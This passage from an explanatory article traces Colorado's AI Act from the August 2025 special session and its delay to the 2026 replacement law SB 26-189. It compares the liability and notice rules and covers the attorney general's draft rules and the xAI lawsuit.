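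Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, argued that the changes would have made Colorado "the only state in the country with a liability system" of this kind, leading to "higher legal risks for all businesses" and less AI development. Rodriguez did not dispute that the rule would be new, but presented it as a chance for Colorado to be first, as it had been with the 2024 Act.

Furman's argument about legal risk was stronger, since a developer has limited control over how customers use its software. But the dispute was over whether the rejected applicant or the vendor should bear the loss when an employer cannot pay, and the vendor is better placed to test the software, set conditions on its use and buy insurance.

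The evidence that businesses would leave Colorado was thin. Technology leaders told TSS Colorado, without giving figures, that joint liability would drive AI development to other states. Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber, who also gave no figures, said he had talked with businesses that were pausing expansions or considering leaving, but those businesses were waiting for relief from the 2024 Act, which a delay would leave in place.

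Business groups also objected to the speed. Furman thanked Rodriguez for not "pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process", and Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, said more time would allow "practical solutions". Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, said the proposed deal "fell short" but did not say how. The sides had been negotiating over the Act for more than a year, but the wording was new. With L.023, for example, senators adopted a new test for liability and abandoned it in a single sitting. Rodriguez himself had warned before the session that this was the wrong time to rewrite the law.

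Organizations of school boards and school executives welcomed the delay because they could not afford to comply by February, according to TSS Colorado. Their concern was time or money rather than joint liability, and SB 4 would have given them until May to comply and lightened their duties. But TSS Colorado also reported that public bodies had joined the opposition to the liability clause, so these concessions had not been enough.

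The lobbying was intense. The Colorado Sun described shouting in the halls outside both chambers, and Senator Julie Gonzales, a Denver Democrat, told her colleagues that they had all witnessed "the stunning brunt of AI leverage". On Sunday all 23 Senate Democrats had voted to advance SB 4 and a tax bill, and all 12 Republicans had voted against. SB 4 needed 18 votes to pass, so Rodriguez could lose no more than five Democrats if the Republicans stayed opposed. TSS Colorado reported that by Monday he saw no path to passage.

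If he had let the bill die, the 2024 Act would have taken effect unchanged on February 1. The unresolved AI dispute was also keeping lawmakers at the Capitol after they had nearly finished the budget. Senator Jeff Bridges, a Democrat, argued that a delay would preserve what he considered real progress. He said he had seen more progress in two and a half days than in the previous two and a half years.

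### From a rewrite to a change of date

On Monday, August 25, Rodriguez offered an amendment that replaced the entire text of SB 4 with the relevant passages of the 2024 Act. It changed "February 1, 2026" to "June 30, 2026", the latest date in the bill's title. The Senate adopted the amendment 34 to 0 and passed the bill 32 to 2, with one Democrat and one Republican opposed.

Titone withdrew as a sponsor of the bill, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road", which left Representative Jennifer Bacon as its House sponsor. That evening the House Appropriations Committee removed a phrase about spending from the title, because the bill no longer included any spending, and the full House gave the bill preliminary approval by 40 votes to 20, according to the Colorado House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025).

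On Sunday the House gave preliminary approval, 44 to 18, to HB 1008, which it had cut down to a delay of the Act until October 1, 2026. On Monday it put off the final vote on that bill and took up SB 4 instead, and it never changed SB 4's date of June 30. National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025) states that the House first voted for October 1 before accepting June 30. The two dates belonged to different bills, and the Colorado House of Representatives' *House Calendar* (2025) for Tuesday lists HB 1008, not SB 4, with October 1 in its title.

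The House passed SB 4 on Tuesday, August 26, 48 to 14. Twelve of the opponents were Democrats, several of whom complained that the legislature was giving in to technology companies. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Representative Sheila Lieder asked, "When private entities wield this much power over people's lives, are we really free?" One of the two Republican opponents was Ron Weinberg, whose own bill would have delayed the Act until August 2027.

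Supporters of the rival bills were happier. Representative William Lindstedt called the delay "extremely prudent", and all four sponsors of HB 1008 added their names to SB 4. So did Senator Mark Baisley, who had tried and failed on Sunday to replace SB 4 with his own bill repealing the Act.

The Senate then approved the House's change to the title and passed the bill again, 29 to 3. All three opponents were Democrats, including Bridges, who had defended the delay the day before. The journal records no reason for his vote. The session ended at 2:29 that afternoon, and Governor Jared Polis signed SB 4 on Thursday, August 28. His spokesperson, Shelby Weiman, said the extra time would "help to ensure we get this right".

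The law that Polis signed, Senate Bill 25B-004, still had the title of the rewrite, which referred to measures "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems" by June 30, 2026. Apart from minor wording, the law changed only dates. It contained no new transparency requirement, joint liability or misuse defense. The official summary printed above the final text still described the bill as introduced, including joint liability, with a note that the summary did not reflect later amendments. All the duties in the 2024 Act remained, and lawmakers would have one regular session, opening on January 14, 2026, to change them before they took effect.

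## The lessons commentators drew, and how the 2026 replacement law tests them

In *Colorado’s AI Act*, an article in Business Law Today, Michael Simon rejected the headlines that called the delay a victory for the technology industry. He cited Axios Denver's count of roughly 150 lobbyists working for more than 100 companies and organizations. He argued that they had won only a delay until June 30, although the Act's sponsors had already offered to wait until May 1. Impact assessments, the right to appeal, developers' documentation and the attorney general's powers had all survived. The industry had obtained "no scope reductions, no big carve-out exemptions, no liability safe harbors."

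Simon expected the law to last. He called the 2026 regular session the industry's "last, best chance" to change it, but argued that "with just months before the new deadline, wholesale changes become practically impossible." He also thought other states' interest in Colorado as a model would discourage lawmakers from weakening the law.

Simon's evidence was weaker than it looked. He counted all four August bills as industry efforts, but SB 4 came from the Act's sponsors and had support from consumer and labor groups. It would have removed the impact assessments and the right to appeal, which Simon listed among the provisions that survived. Those provisions survived because lawmakers could not agree on a replacement, so their survival was a poor reason to expect them to last.

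Supporters of the Act, such as Representative Brianna Titone, blamed the companies for the failure. Business groups and some Democrats blamed a lack of time. Senator Jeff Bridges thought that a deal was within reach and that the delay "buys us that time."

The 2026 session offered a rough test of these two explanations. If time had been the main problem, lawmakers might have agreed on something close to the Sunday text given more time. If the companies would never accept joint liability, more time would not help unless the sponsors dropped that provision.

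Businesses had to decide whether to keep preparing for a law that might change. Simon advised them to continue with impact assessments, risk programs, staff training and reviews of vendor contracts, because the obligations had not changed. If his forecast was wrong, they would spend some money preparing for duties that never took effect.

### The working group and the new bill

Governor Jared Polis convened a working group of technology organizations and consumer advocates to find a solution, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules*. Boudjalis writes in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* that the group's proposal, known as the KILO draft, would replace most of the 2024 Act's rules on managing risk with consumer notices, plain-language disclosures, human review and record-keeping.

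By the time lawmakers had a bill, the 2024 Act was also in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined the challenge. On April 27 a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement while the case continued, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 four days later, on May 1. Its sponsors told Axios that repealing the 2024 Act would make the lawsuit moot. Axios reported that the bill reflected many of the working group's recommendations and described its rules as "designed to appease the tech industry." Rodriguez said the bill protected consumers without being "onerous" for developers or the businesses that use AI.

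The bill passed easily. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records a 5 to 0 vote in the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee, which had passed SB 4 by only 4 to 3 the previous August. The full Senate approved the bill 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The Senate accepted the House's changes on May 12, and Polis signed the bill on May 14.

The sponsors listed in the signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, come from nearly every side of the August dispute. They include all four sponsors of HB 1008, as well as Senator Mark Baisley, who had tried to repeal the Act, and Titone, who had withdrawn from SB 4 rather than support a delay.

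Polis signed the replacement almost seven weeks before the 2024 Act's delayed start on June 30, but the main part of the new law does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Because the new law does not change the June 30 date, read literally it left the 2024 duties in effect for the second half of 2026, with the court order as the main obstacle to enforcing them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, nevertheless describes the 2024 Act as "never implemented."

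### What changed from the Sunday text

The table compares how SB 4, as it stood on the night of August 24, 2025, and the law Polis signed would apply to the rejected job applicant in the earlier example.

| | SB 4, Sunday text | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | Those used as a "contributing factor" in eight kinds of decision | Those whose output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, in seven kinds of decision |
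| **Notice before the decision** | Sent directly to her, naming the vendor, product and version | A prominent public notice is enough |
| **Information after the rejection** | On request, a description and list of the sources of the characteristics that most influenced the output | Within 30 days, a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's role; on request, details of the tool and the data used |
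| **Correction** | Any inaccurate data, whatever the outcome | Factual errors after an adverse outcome, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| **Human review** | None | Yes, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| **Vendor's liability for the employer's violation** | Joint and several, unless the vendor proved misuse and met other conditions | Fault divided in discrimination cases, with no new joint liability |
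| **Time to fix a violation** | None specified | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

The new law calls these systems "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). It drops legal services from the list of covered decisions. In most cases it also exempts health-care providers and health plans subject to the federal privacy law HIPAA, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes such accommodations as "absent or underdeveloped" in the 2024 Act.

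Makers of general-purpose chatbots also gained an exclusion, which applies if nobody markets or configures the chatbot for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use. The law has no exemption for small companies, so it covers both the employer and the vendor in the example.

Consumers lost the most in the notice requirements. The employer can now post a link near its application form instead of telling the woman directly which product it will use. After the rejection, she will learn what part the tool played, and can ask what types of data it used and where they came from. She may find out that it used her employment history, but the statute does not entitle her to know that the gap in it lowered her score. The 2024 Act would have entitled her to the principal reasons for the decision.

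The rejected applicant did gain one right that SB 4's sponsors had been ready to give up. She can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That reviewer must have the training and authority to override it, and must look at the relevant primary evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output. But an employer with thousands of rejected applicants could argue that reviewing every decision would cost too much to be commercially reasonable.

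SB 26-189 also cost much less than the Sunday text, which included about $2.3 million in new spending. Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, enough for less than half a position.

### Who pays under the 2026 law

The new law largely settles the 2025 dispute over joint liability in favor of its opponents. It confirms that a developer or deployer can be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws for a decision that a covered system materially influenced, but courts must divide fault between them "based on their relative fault." The same section creates no joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law."

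In the earlier example, where the employer is bankrupt and the vendor is 20 percent at fault, the woman would probably collect only $20,000 of her $100,000 under the 2026 law.

The result is uncertain because dividing fault between two companies does not by itself decide how much each owes the plaintiff. SB 26-189 leaves that question to existing law, and Colorado's usual limit on what each company owes may not cover every statutory violation.

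Vendors also gained broader protection than the misuse defense had offered. Under the new section, a vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Unlike SB 4, the new law does not require vendors to have tried to prevent misuse, so a vendor that expected customers to ignore its instructions could still avoid liability under this section.

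L.023, the amendment that senators adopted and then reversed in August, had already combined an intended-use test with a division of fault. The 2026 law kept both but dropped the amendment's joint liability and its test of what the developer could reasonably anticipate.

Another clause voids contract terms that protect either company from paying damages for its own discriminatory acts, so a vendor cannot use its standard terms to make the employer cover the vendor's 20 percent. The clause makes an exception for vendors when a customer uses the tool outside its intended purpose, provided the vendor supplied the required documentation. Both companies can still insure themselves. Holland & Knight told businesses to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

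### Which readings held up

Simon's forecast was wrong. Lawmakers rewrote the entire 2024 Act less than two months before it was due to take effect. Davis Polk, another law firm, calls the result "decidedly narrower" and lists what it omits, including risk-management programs, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The new law includes the sector exemptions and limits on liability that the industry had failed to get in August. It keeps weaker forms of developer documentation, correction rights, human review and enforcement by the attorney general.

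Simon assumed that a close deadline would protect the Act. But by May the Act's chief sponsor was sponsoring the bill to replace it, and if the deadline had passed without a replacement, the state would have been defending a law that few of its politicians still wanted.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the replacement more favorably, as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This view is only partly convincing, because the 2024 Act was also about outcomes and required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. SB 26-189 requires the vendor to disclose the risks it knows about, but does not require the vendor or the company using the tool to test it for bias. The threat of a discrimination lawsuit gives both companies a reason to test, although a rejected applicant may struggle to learn enough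 to sue.

Bridges was right that lawmakers could reach a deal with more time, though the time that mattered was mostly spent outside the Capitol. Because the working group had already produced a draft, lawmakers could pass the bill eleven days after its introduction, not much longer than the six-day special session. This supports the complaint that the August session was too rushed to negotiate new legal language.

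The 2026 law does not show that more time alone would have saved the Sunday agreement, because it left out joint liability. Titone and Rodriguez had correctly identified that provision as the real obstacle. Their broader charge, that the companies would accept no responsibility for their products, fits the outcome less well, because the new law names developers as possible defendants in discrimination cases and still passed almost unanimously.

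Businesses that followed Simon's advice did some work that the new law does not require, mainly on impact assessments and risk programs. Their contract reviews and record-keeping were more useful, because SB 26-189 restricts contract terms and requires developers and deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years.

Simon's claim about other states is harder to judge. Civil Beat's *HB 2500* (2026) summarizes a Hawaii bill that would have regulated "algorithmic decision systems," including through developer disclosures and rights to access and correct data. The bill's wording closely resembles SB 4's rewrite, so its drafters may have borrowed from the bill that failed in Colorado rather than the law that survived. On February 6, 2026, a Hawaii House committee recommended deferring the bill.

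The events are also evidence against passing a law first and repairing it later, the approach Polis used to justify signing the 2024 Act. Legislators took two years to revise the Act and ended up replacing it. Because Colorado never enforced the original, it gained no evidence on whether impact assessments or a duty of care would have reduced discrimination.

### Draft rules, deadlines and the xAI lawsuit

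SB 26-189 left important details to Attorney General Phil Weiser, requiring him to adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on what people must be told after an adverse decision, and on correction and human review. His department published draft rules on August 11, 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the draft rules also cover a separate law on chatbot safety.

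The drafts gave businesses more to do than they had expected. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, noted that the August version extended duties to "midstream" developers and proposed detailed standards for disclosures and human review. The law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned that the rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest.

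Much of the argument was about when a system "materially influences" a decision, a question that replaced the old dispute over "substantial factor." The department first proposed two possible standards, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. It planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23, but the revised version is dated October 6.

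According to Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the rules in that version would presume that a tool had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and the decision was "consistent with the outcome" the tool suggested. In the example, a recruiter who saw the woman's low score and then rejected her would trigger the presumption. The employer could rebut it by showing, for instance, that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information about her.

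Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter might reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool. He is right that agreement alone proves little. But the employer can rebut the presumption, and is far more likely than the applicant to have records of how it made the decision.

The October draft would also restore some information the statute had left out. A person who asked for her data would receive the tool's final score or ranking, and the employer would have to name the sources of her data. Crenshaw wants to limit both duties to categories, arguing that scores could reveal how proprietary models work and that companies cannot trace every source.

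Consumer groups thought the rules were still too weak. At the October 26 hearing, Kara Williams of the privacy advocacy group EPIC testified that many of the rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility."

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups also pressed Weiser for more time that day. The US Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. Weiser's department had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw points out that this promise would not bind future enforcement decisions.

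The request has some merit, because final rules were still outstanding two months before the start date. But the law already offers companies some protection. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks a fix is possible and the company has not violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. Weiser may also lack the power to grant a longer delay, since the legislature set the January 1 date. The signed text does not make that date conditional on his finishing the rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way.

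In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, an article on the trade site Auton AI News, Mills (2026) reported on October 8 that the xAI case was continuing, and that enforcement was suspended. The sponsors had predicted that repeal would make the case moot. The suspension presumably concerned the 2024 Act, because its replacement had not yet started. Axios had warned in May that the replacement would probably attract lawsuits too, since President Trump's executive order against state AI regulation appeared to target Colorado. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still listed January 1, 2027 as the compliance date.
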